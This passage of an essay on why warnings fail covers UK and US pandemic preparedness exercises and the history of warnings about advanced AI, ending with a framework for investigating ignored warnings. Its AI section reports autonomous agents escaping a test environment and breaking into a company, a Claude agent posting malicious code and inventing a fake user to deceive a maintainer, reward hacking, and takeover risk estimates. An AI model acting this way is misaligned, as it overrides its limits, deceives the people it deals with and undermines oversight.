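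Part of the reason was that officials also had to plan for a possible departure from the European Union without a deal, which was more urgent because it had a set date and the next pandemic did not. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* describes how this planning took priority over the Cygnus work, which was already two years late.

The Readiness Board also reassured the people who should have been worried. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told Hallett's inquiry that officials had briefed him on Cygnus and the Board, and that he concluded essentially everything was in hand because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen". But the department had been noting internally that the programme lacked resources. When a committee is formally responsible for a warning, its existence can persuade everyone else that they need not think about it.

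Few outsiders could correct this impression. Lambert's *Video shows key UK official in 2016 anticipating a pandemic* reports that England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, did speak about the failings at an event in November 2016. But only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services in each area, had taken part. The Local Government Association did not see the findings until another body's legal action led to their release in 2020.

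### Crimson Contagion

A larger American exercise, Crimson Contagion, followed from 13 to 16 August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House's National Security Council. In the scenario, tourists catch a new flu virus in China and carry it home, and doctors find the first American case in Chicago. The exercise picked up the story 47 days after that case. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

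The findings in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) are specific to a degree that few risk warnings ever reach:

- The health department was supposed to lead the national response, but it had no means of giving tasks to other federal departments.
- It had too little money for the job. It would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic strain appeared, and the law that pays for hurricanes and floods did not clearly cover a pandemic.
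- The country could not make enough masks, needles, drugs or vaccines, and would not be able to import them, because every other country would be buying too.

The document was hardly hedged, but the people who had it mostly lacked the power to fix the problems it described. The health department could not give itself $10 billion or authority over other departments, since those decisions belonged to Congress and the president. The department's covering letter asked the participants to find "workable solutions" together, though most of them were states, hospitals and companies that could not change federal law either. The handling instructions told recipients to share the document only with people who needed it and to lock up unattended copies. The public got the full text in September 2020, after someone filed a freedom of information request.

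HuffPost, citing *The New York Times*, reported that the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons. This is accurate but slightly unfair as criticism, because the report's covering letter is dated 9 December 2019 and the final version January 2020, which left almost no time to act on it.

*After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counts 74 exercises for biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal agency. GAO reviewed 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks and drew more than 500 findings from them. It also found that the agencies did not routinely look at the results together to see which problems kept recurring. Blunt wording does little to help one finding stand out among 500 when nobody is responsible for checking whether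 it has come up before. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) concluded that officials and experts had been warning of gaps in planning for decades.

### Two hundred deaths

The Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises both simulated flu pandemics. Britain had, in Hallett's words, "prepared for the wrong pandemic" because of how officials had recorded the risk.

The British government assesses national risks by imagining a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, which departments plan against. It had two such scenarios for infectious disease, one for pandemic flu and one for a new disease other than flu.

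| Year of assessment | Worst-case deaths, pandemic flu | Worst-case deaths, new disease other than flu |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

COVID-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in the United Kingdom by June 2023, over a thousand times the figure in the right-hand column.

In 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that a new infectious disease was "likely", but added that beyond this it could suggest "no estimate of likelihood or impact". The department needed a scenario, so it took one from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–03 and nobody in Britain. As a result, planners received the small, definite figure of 200 instead of the experts' statement that they did not know how bad the disease could be.

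This case shows that removing the hedges can make a warning worse. The committee's caveat was the most useful thing it said, because it was a reason to investigate further and keep options open. The number that replaced it was clearer and easier to act on, but wrong by a factor of a thousand.

UK planners prepared for only small outbreaks of new diseases other than flu. Public Health England defined a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease as a few hundred cases, and its head told the COVID-19 inquiry that the agency had never planned for mass testing or contact tracing. No exercise in any of the four UK nations rehearsed lockdowns or an epidemic of a new disease other than flu. In 2016 the health department began to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, then paused the work to save staff time. The flu plans did not fill these gaps, because they largely assumed that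 people would be infected and dealt with the consequences.

Part of the officials' defence was that experts across the Western world agreed flu was the greatest danger, and Britain's chief medical advisers still think it is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it did not realistically have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett rejects some witnesses' claim that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because two coronaviruses had already caused lethal outbreaks since 2002. She seems right, since it did not take unusual foresight to ask what would happen if the next one spread more easily. A scenario with a few thousand deaths, or a few tens of thousands, would have been enough to raise the question of testing.

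Vague wording did do damage elsewhere in the British system. By 2019 the Welsh government's main risk register had replaced its entry on pandemic flu with the term "disruption event". Andrew Goodall, now Wales's most senior civil servant, admitted that the risks were "too generalised", which had probably given false assurance. In Northern Ireland the health department's register for 2018–19 noted that the health and care sector "may be unable to respond" to an emergency because of poor planning. Little happened after this hedged internal warning, but the department said it had no money to act on it, and firmer wording would not have changed that.

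### The alarm of 30 January 2020

All of these warnings concerned a pandemic that might come. On 30 January 2020, WHO's director-general declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert the International Health Regulations then provided. There were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. WHO advised countries to find cases early, isolate them and trace their contacts.

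Countries did not have to follow that advice. The Regulations oblige them to report outbreaks and build up their defences, but define the recommendations that accompany an emergency as non-binding. A government that goes beyond WHO's advice, and significantly disrupts international travel or trade in doing so, must give WHO its reasons, but a government that ignored the advice and did nothing did not have to explain itself.

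The director-general also gave rich countries a reason to relax by saying that his greatest concern was the virus reaching countries with weaker health systems. In London, where people widely believed that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, it was easy to read this as a warning for other countries.

*COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, examined what happened next. WHO had set up the Panel at its members' request, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". A minority of governments, many of them in Asia, moved quickly to contain the virus. Most waited to see what would happen, and many took strong measures only when their intensive care wards were filling up. The Panel thought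 that WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier, when its expert committee first met, but the weeks that governments wasted afterwards mattered more. In Britain, 53 days passed between the declaration and the order to stay at home. Hallett later called the response of the country's governments "too little, too late", North Edinburgh News reported in *COVID verdict*.

The Panel also found evidence that wording matters. On 11 March the director-general began to call the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal meaning under the Regulations and did not change what WHO was asking countries to do, yet the Panel found that it focused attention in a way that the formal declaration of a "public health emergency of international concern" had not. That phrase is long, and few ministers can have known that it was WHO's highest alert. Still, the effect of the word is hard to separate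 from that of the news. By 11 March there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries and Italy had locked down, so governments might have taken the outbreak seriously that week whatever WHO had called it.

### Preparedness in 2026

Governments have since fixed some of these faults. Britain's 2022 risk assessment includes broader scenarios for pandemics and new diseases, though Hallett regards it as a work in progress. In 2024, countries agreed to amend the International Health Regulations to add a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the old one, but the recommendations that go with it are still not binding.

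The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), which announced its latest assessment on 18 May, is as blunt as the 2019 foreword: "the world is not safer from pandemics". It finds that new initiatives have improved some aspects of preparedness, but that political divisions, environmental damage and growing travel have cancelled out the gains. Development aid has fallen to its lowest level since 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026) quotes the Board as saying that pandemic risk was "moving in the wrong direction". Etemaad Daily's *World less prepared for next pandemic despite COVID-19* reports that on 17 May WHO declared another international emergency, over Ebola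 in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda.

The Board called the danger of a new pandemic "real" and "near term", again without giving a number. It made three requests this time, down from seven. It asked governments to secure money for preparedness and for the first days of an outbreak, and to finish negotiating the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to share vaccines, tests and treatments more fairly. It also asked for a permanent, independent body to track pandemic risk, a job the Board has done since 2018 under a mandate that ends this year.

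## Early warnings about advanced AI

Unlike public health bodies, writers on advanced AI had no earlier disaster of the same kind to point to, and for most of the past 75 years they were describing machines that nobody knew how to build. Their texts are still warnings, so readers can ask the same questions the water authority would ask about the dam: what is the harm, how likely is it, how soon could it happen, who should act, and how?

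### Machines nobody could build

The mathematician Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener explained how this might happen in a December 1959 lecture to American scientists, published as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). A program that learned to play checkers could already beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener warned that such machines work faster than people can follow, so an owner may understand what a machine is doing only when it is too late to stop it. He gave the example of a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles. He wrote that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time had better be "quite sure" that its purpose is the one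 they want.

Wiener described the danger better than most people did for the next forty years, but gave readers little to act on. He warned that machines "may be both effective and dangerous". If the rules of a war game did not match what a country wanted, he thought it "more than likely" that a machine trained on the game "may" win on points at the cost of national survival. He gave no date for any of this, and he asked readers to "exert the full strength of our imagination" about where new machines might lead, which no official could have carried out.

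Wiener was well known, though. TIME's *Come the Revolution*, written a few years after his book *Cybernetics* (1948), describes him as a prophet to whom "hardheaded businessmen" listened. Many of them agreed that the revolution he predicted was already under way.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

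The warning lies entirely in that proviso. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* omits it, so the sentence reads like an advertisement. Good was not calling for restraint, since he wrote in the same paper that human survival depended on building the machine early. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that by 1998 Good suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had already complained, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences".

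### Warnings with a programme attached

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, and only later turned to the problem Good had skipped. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, he argued that a powerful AI with carelessly chosen goals could kill everyone without malice, because people are made of atoms it could use for something else. He admitted he had no precise calculation but called sudden jumps in machine intelligence "the dominant probability".

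Yudkowsky gave no date for the intelligence explosion, and the Singularity Institute wrote in a summary of its position that it "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur". The chapter argued for starting without a date because researchers able to give an AI safe goals would need years of training before anyone urgently needed them. This was a better request than Wiener's, but only a handful of people were in a position to act on it.

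The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reached far more readers. In the preface, Bostrom apologised for an "unsightly smudge" of words like "possibly" and "might", but said he had placed each one with care. The book's central argument is that the first superintelligence "may" shape the future of life from Earth, "could easily" have goals unlike any human's, and "would likely" have reasons to gather resources without limit. A reader who takes those words to mean 30, 50 and 70 per cent gets about 10 per cent for all three together, while one who takes them to mean 70, 80 and 90 gets about 50. Readers cannot tell from the book which estimate is closer to what Bostrom meant.

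The book sold well despite its hedging. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* attributes this partly to timing, since AI had recently made striking advances and everyday software was starting to seem able to reason.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on research priorities. The letter mentioned AI's "potential pitfalls" and called for more research on keeping AI systems reliable and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, Elon Musk gave $10 million, and 37 research teams had grants by July. Of all the AI warnings before 2023, this one came closest to getting what its signatories asked for, but their request was inexpensive and nobody opposed it.

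*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, asked machine learning researchers to work on five kinds of accident. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to (a side effect), or cover up a mess so that it no longer saw any (reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the designers wanted). The other three problems were supervising tasks that take too much time or money for people to check, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. Amodei and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. Researchers took up all five problems, perhaps because the paper read like a list of projects.

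### The readers who founded laboratories

Some powerful people did listen to the early warnings. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, then a technology investor, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email that came out in a later lawsuit, Altman told Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if someone was going to build it anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December.

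DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a similar history. Its co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was the number one risk of the century, and its founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Amodei and Olah left OpenAI with several colleagues, largely over how seriously it took safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Altman joked in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, which Yudkowsky had not intended.

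These readers received the warning, understood it, believed it and acted. Such a warning describes a technology as both enormously powerful and dangerous in careless hands. Someone who believes this, and thinks a rival will go ahead anyway, has a reason to build it first. I. J. Good had drawn much the same conclusion in 1965. Clearer wording would, if anything, have made this worse, because the more vivid the description of the machine, the more a capable reader wants to be the one who controls it.

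The warnings did not create the industry, since Google was already spending heavily on neural networks and had bought DeepMind before Bostrom's book came out. The founders would also argue that laboratories run by people worried about AI risk do more safety research than others would have done in their place. That may be true, but there is no way to test it.

Safety research itself had unintended effects. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. RLHF was partly an attempt to solve the supervision problem, but it also made language models pleasant enough to sell, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

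### Two statements in 2023

ChatGPT's success gave warnings about AI a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second letter, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The letter phrased the harms as questions, such as whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", which committed it to even less than saying that the harms "may" occur.

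Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the danger.

| Warning | How likely is the harm? | How soon? | Who should act? | What should they do? |
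|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | "May"; "more than likely" for one war game | No date | Scientists | Think harder about where machines lead |
| Good | Depends on a "docile" machine | Machine likely before 2000 | Computer scientists | Build it early |
| Yudkowsky | No figure | No date | Students of global risk | Train researchers before they are needed |
| Bostrom | "May", "could easily", "would likely" | Expert survey: even odds of human-level AI by 2040 | Educated readers | Study how to control it |
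| 2015 letter | No figure | No date | AI researchers | Expand safety research |
| Concrete Problems | No figure | As systems spread | Machine learning researchers | Solve five problems |
| Pause letter | No figure | Now | AI laboratories, then governments | Stop for six months |
| Extinction sentence | No figure | No date | Everyone | Treat it as a priority |

None of the eight warnings quantifies the harm. The pause letter is by far the most specific in the last two columns, and every major developer turned it down. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, the same month he signed it. The extinction sentence did not specify an action or who should take it, which is why the heads of the laboratories could sign it and carry on as before, and officials could agree with it just as easily.

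### What governments did

Many officials responded. Eight days after the extinction sentence, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. It met that November at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and commissioned an international scientific report on the risks. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States followed with its own, where Christiano ran the safety work. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence aloud to the European Parliament. The EU added rules for the most capable general-purpose models to its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.

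President Biden got voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July 2023. That October he ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the Senate, months of forums with industry leaders and critics ended in a "roadmap" that proposed raising federal spending on AI to $32 billion a year. California's governor vetoed one safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, mostly about disclosure, in 2025.

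No government imposed the moratorium. Neither institute could force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, and Congress passed no law on catastrophic risk. Governments took the warning seriously enough to study the problem, but they left AI companies to decide what to build.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. Coxon also objected to private companies deciding such things alone. The claim that spread was that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

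Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Hinton and several former OpenAI researchers had given similar warnings with much less effect. Coxon's wording does not explain the difference, since "could" is as weak a hedge as any of Wiener's. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which recent events had dried out. In July, for example, autonomous agents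 from OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident made people more receptive to warnings about AI, as the MERS outbreak had made South Korea more receptive to warnings about epidemics, though on a smaller scale.

Congress was alarmed but did little. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members, mostly Democrats, calling for action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a select committee and a ban on superintelligence. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. One senior Democrat said that people who brought "extreme predictions" usually undermined their own credibility, so blunt wording also put off at least one lawmaker. BNN Bloomberg's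 *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that President Trump was not worried about extinction, and WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) describes him as more concerned about falling behind China.

By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer, had listed three serious proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.

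The executive branch had already acted on a narrower danger. Earlier in the year it had Anthropic restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities, and it had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). Hacking is a familiar threat that security agencies already handle, but no agency is responsible for extinction risk. The White House also announced a framework for evaluating advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*), so outsiders cannot tell which test results would lead to which actions.

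Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. On 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such sale ever. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety had led a public statement the day before about the risks Anthropic was taking, and that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed it by 24 November.

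### The Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave the fullest warning of the autumn in Toronto, on the evenings of 9 to 11 November, at a lecture series that Hinton hosts. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Christiano opened with "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems running the world while anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, was as helpless as an ordinary citizen trying to stop the US military.

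Christiano also gave numbers for the harm, which none of the eight earlier texts had done. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible. A week later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

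Readers can misunderstand even carefully stated probabilities. The line under Wells's headline is "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50 per cent. Christiano gave even odds only for a takeover, under one condition, and called many deaths "reasonably likely" if a takeover happened. Readers may also take Christiano's 10 per cent as equivalent to Hubinger's. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, which at its lower bound means about 1 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Christiano's covers one year, so it implies an annual risk about ten times as high. Hubinger meant extinction and Christiano meant takeover, which not everyone would die in, but that difference accounts for little of the gap.

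Christiano also made a specific request, that laboratories stop improving their training algorithms until thieves can no longer steal the results, which would take months and possibly a year. Otherwise, Christiano argued, if a company later slowed down for safety, its methods could be stolen and a rival could race ahead. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, and so is better placed than most people who give such warnings to see the request carried out, but was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that Christiano thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but admitted that few people share the view. Neither company had announced such a pause by early December.

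### Which predictions came true

The early writers were mostly right about how machines would misbehave. Wiener expected learning machines to surprise their makers and to pursue the literal goal they were given, and both now happen routinely. Friends of his thought a machine would play chess at master level within 10 to 25 years, and the program Belle earned the title of US master in 1983. Reward hacking and harmful side effects, once illustrated with a hypothetical cleaning robot, now occur in real systems. In the example Christiano gave in Toronto, a Claude agent being tested by Britain's AI Security Institute posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a fake user to persuade the maintainer to accept it. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected"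 behaviour by its models.

Early warnings about advanced AI were often wrong about dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but none was built. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, but no superhuman intelligence had appeared by the end of 2023. Critics count these as false alarms. The sudden jump in AI capability that Yudkowsky warned of has not happened either. AI has improved over years and at enormous expense, although fast progress in the last year has weakened this point. Today's models also seem fairly well disposed towards people for the most part, but nobody knows how far that will carry over to much more capable ones.

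Nobody can yet judge the central claims, about loss of control and extinction. The researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil puts it at about 20 per cent, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. What happens by 2029 will favour one of these forecasts.

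The risk estimates are harder to check. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk of a takeover in the next year is 10 per cent, as Christiano suggests, or 1 per cent. The probability of a safe year is 0.90 under the first estimate and 0.99 under the second, so after a safe year the chance that the first is right falls only from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that will be very weak evidence against Christiano's estimate, though many people will treat it as a refutation. And if the risk really is 10 per cent a year, people who wait for better evidence are exposed to that risk while they wait.

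## Finding out why a warning failed

The warnings about banks, pandemics and AI ran into different kinds of obstacles. To compare them, an investigator can ask the same six questions about each warning, in the same order, relying as far as possible on what people wrote, said or did before the event.

1. **Did the warning exist before the event?** Look for a dated message to a particular reader, not a sign such as wet ground below the dam or an engineer's private worry.
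2. **Did it reach someone with power?** Minutes and distribution lists are better evidence than a publication date.
3. **Did that person understand it?** Look at how the reader described the warning to others. An official who mentioned "a letter about maintenance" had missed the point.
4. **Did that person believe it?** An official may repeat a warning accurately and think it wrong.
5. **Was there an instrument to use?** This means a legal power, a budget or a practical measure that would have reduced the harm.
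6. **Did anyone gain from using it?** Find out who would have paid for the precaution, and who would have got the credit.

The first question answered "no" shows where the warning stopped, but the investigator still has to answer the remaining questions. Suppose the water authority misread the engineer's letter and also had no legal right to lower the reservoir, which belonged to a power company. A clearer letter would have helped the authority understand the danger, but the flood would still have happened.

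| Warning | Existed before? | Reached someone with power? | Understood? | Believed? | Instrument? | Gain from acting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF reports, 2004–07 | Partly: no scale | Yes | Mostly not | No; IMF staff misjudged it too | Some, with bank regulators | Little during a boom |
| Rajan's speech, 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some, with supervisors | Little during a boom |
| BIS, from the 1990s | Yes, without a date | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed | No: costs came first |
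| Bank of England, 2006–07 | Partly: losses too low | Yes | Yes | In part | Banks could hold back, but the Bank could not make them | No: rivals would take the business |
| Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Little within one term of office |
| Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but short of staff | Little: Brexit had a deadline |
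| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Yes | In part | Yes | Yes | Only with Congress and the president | Little, and weeks to act |
| WHO emergency, January 2020 | Yes | Yes | In part | Slowly, in most countries | Yes | Little until wards filled |
| Wiener and Good, 1960–65 | Yes | A few businessmen | In part | As a distant prospect | No | No |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among future founders | Yes | Yes, from building AI first |
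| Pause letter, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, for laboratories | No: rivals would pull ahead |

Some of these answers are arguable, and the last column is the least reliable, because it is easy to invent a reason afterwards why an official had nothing to gain. That column is best supported for the banks, where Gieve heard the reasons from chief executives at the time. Its only clear "yes" is for the readers of *Superintelligence* who went on to found laboratories, and they did not do what Bostrom had asked.

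Most of the warnings got past the third question, and only the IMF reports clearly stopped there. We can learn little about warnings in general from this proportion, since these eleven are famous mainly because people think they failed.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was easier to foresee than it was. It distorts answers to the first question most.

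Suppose a water authority looks after 1,000 dams and gets 50 letters every winter from engineers worried about one of them. One dam fails every other winter, and the authority has always had a letter about it. It receives 100 letters for each dam that fails, so a dam named in a letter has a 1 per cent chance of failing. That is 20 times the average risk of 1 in 2,000, and probably worth an inspection. After a failure, critics can truthfully say that engineers warned of it, but at the inquiry the letter will sound far more alarming than a 1 per cent risk.

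Anyone investigating why a warning failed should also look at the other warnings decision makers received. In the Bank of England's 2007 report, the largest estimated loss came from a flu pandemic, and the IMF's most prominent warning was about the dollar. A government that had prepared for whatever the two institutions stressed most would have bought antiviral drugs and defended itself against a currency crash that never came.

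For *Who saw it coming?* (2014), the political scientists Andrew Hindmoor and Allan McConnell tried to avoid hindsight bias by reading what people in Britain had written before the banking crisis. They went through the Chancellor's speeches, reports by the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, parliamentary questions, newspaper editorials, banks' annual reports, credit ratings and the work of academic economists. They found that few people inside or outside government had recognised significant vulnerabilities in the financial sector.

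The range of sources makes this hard to dismiss. Editorial writers and opposition MPs had no duty to reassure anyone. Hindmoor and McConnell also looked at share prices, which ought to have fallen if many investors had been privately worried. But written records can miss private doubts. The chief executives who told Gieve they expected a correction probably didn't say so in their annual reports.

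McConnell (2014), in *Failures to Anticipate the Global Financial Crisis*, lists five conditions that would have to hold before anyone could fairly say that officials ignored the signs. The two researchers looked for them mainly in the United States and Britain, and found that none held to any significant degree:

- Clear signals had to come from credible sources. In fact profits were strong and inflation steady, and some people regarded a bank's risk manager as a "professional pessimist".
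- The threat had to seem important enough to justify early action. Terrorism and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan seemed more pressing.
- Institutions had to pass the signals on, but nobody was joining them up.
- Acting had to be worth more than doing nothing. King said later that any regulator who tried to restrain the banks in a boom would have faced a "massively difficult task".
- Decision makers had to have a pathological attitude to evidence of failure. McConnell thinks they had an ordinary one, shaped by a belief that markets correct themselves, so that bad news looked temporary.

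The last condition is too strict. The head of a bank who expects a crash and plans to get out just before it is ignoring a warning, but not pathologically. A reader, Jonathan Oates, made a similar objection in a comment on McConnell's article, accusing bankers and regulators of "wilful blindness" and noting that some bankers bet against assets they were recommending to clients. He also pointed to surveys by the economists Jamie Galbraith and Dirk Bezemer of people who had predicted trouble. McConnell replied that somebody is always predicting a crisis in housing, drugs or the environment, and that such routine warnings lose their value.

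Other writers say that people saw the crisis coming and the authorities let it happen. MoneyWeek's *Don't believe the excuses* says it is untrue that nobody foresaw the crisis. The think tank Policy Exchange (2012) complains that strong credit growth, excesses in commercial property lending and banks' reliance on borrowing from markets "were all identified but nothing was done". The Conversation reported that King conceded in 2012 that the Bank should have "shouted from the rooftops".

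Much of this disagreement is about what counts as seeing a crisis coming. Bank staff did list the weak points that Policy Exchange has in mind, but Hindmoor and McConnell are right that hardly anyone in authority thought they added up to a serious danger. This weakens the claim that hedging was to blame, because hedging could not have hidden much alarm if few people were alarmed.

### Testing the case against hedging

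Set out in full, the argument that hedging caused the failures has four premises:

1. The warnings were hedged.
2. The hedges made them sound weaker than their authors really thought the danger was.
3. Readers would have believed a plain version.
4. Readers who believed it would have had the means and a reason to act.

If all four hold, plainer wording would have changed what happened.

The IMF, the Bank of England and Bostrom hedged. The BIS and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board mostly didn't, and the Cygnus report stated the problem bluntly but was vague about the remedy. Hedging seems more common in diplomacy and intelligence. In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto found that most official analyses of political trouble abroad either were not clearly presented as warnings or contained warnings that were "highly hedged, opaque or hidden".

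It is harder to show that the authors were more worried than they sounded. A few people at the IMF were, but most of the staff apparently meant what they wrote.

The IMF's warnings are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. In the same years, it gave the same governments a clear warning about the dollar and a vague one about banks, and only the first led to a formal consultation. This supports the argument that hedged warnings fail, but the two warnings also differed in other ways. IMF staff put the dollar first because they thought it was the greater danger, and governments may have found it easier to discuss trade than the health of their own banks.

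People often disbelieved plainly worded warnings, such as Rajan's speech and the IMF's trillion-dollar estimate. The best support for the third premise is the WHO's switch to the word "pandemic" in March 2020, though the news from Italy may explain the response that followed.

Readers who believed a warning often lacked the means or a reason to act. British ministers left most of the Cygnus recommendations unfinished, and American health officials had no power to appropriate the money that Crimson Contagion had shown they needed.

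Hedged warnings also sometimes work. The 2015 open letter on AI spoke mildly of "potential pitfalls" and won funding for the research it called for. So hedging is neither necessary nor sufficient for a warning to fail. It could still decide the outcome in a particular case, and the IMF reports are the most plausible example, since their readers did take away the wrong message. But even a reader who understood the danger would have had to believe it despite the IMF's own cheerful summary, and then restrain a profitable industry during a boom.

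### What persuades governments about wars

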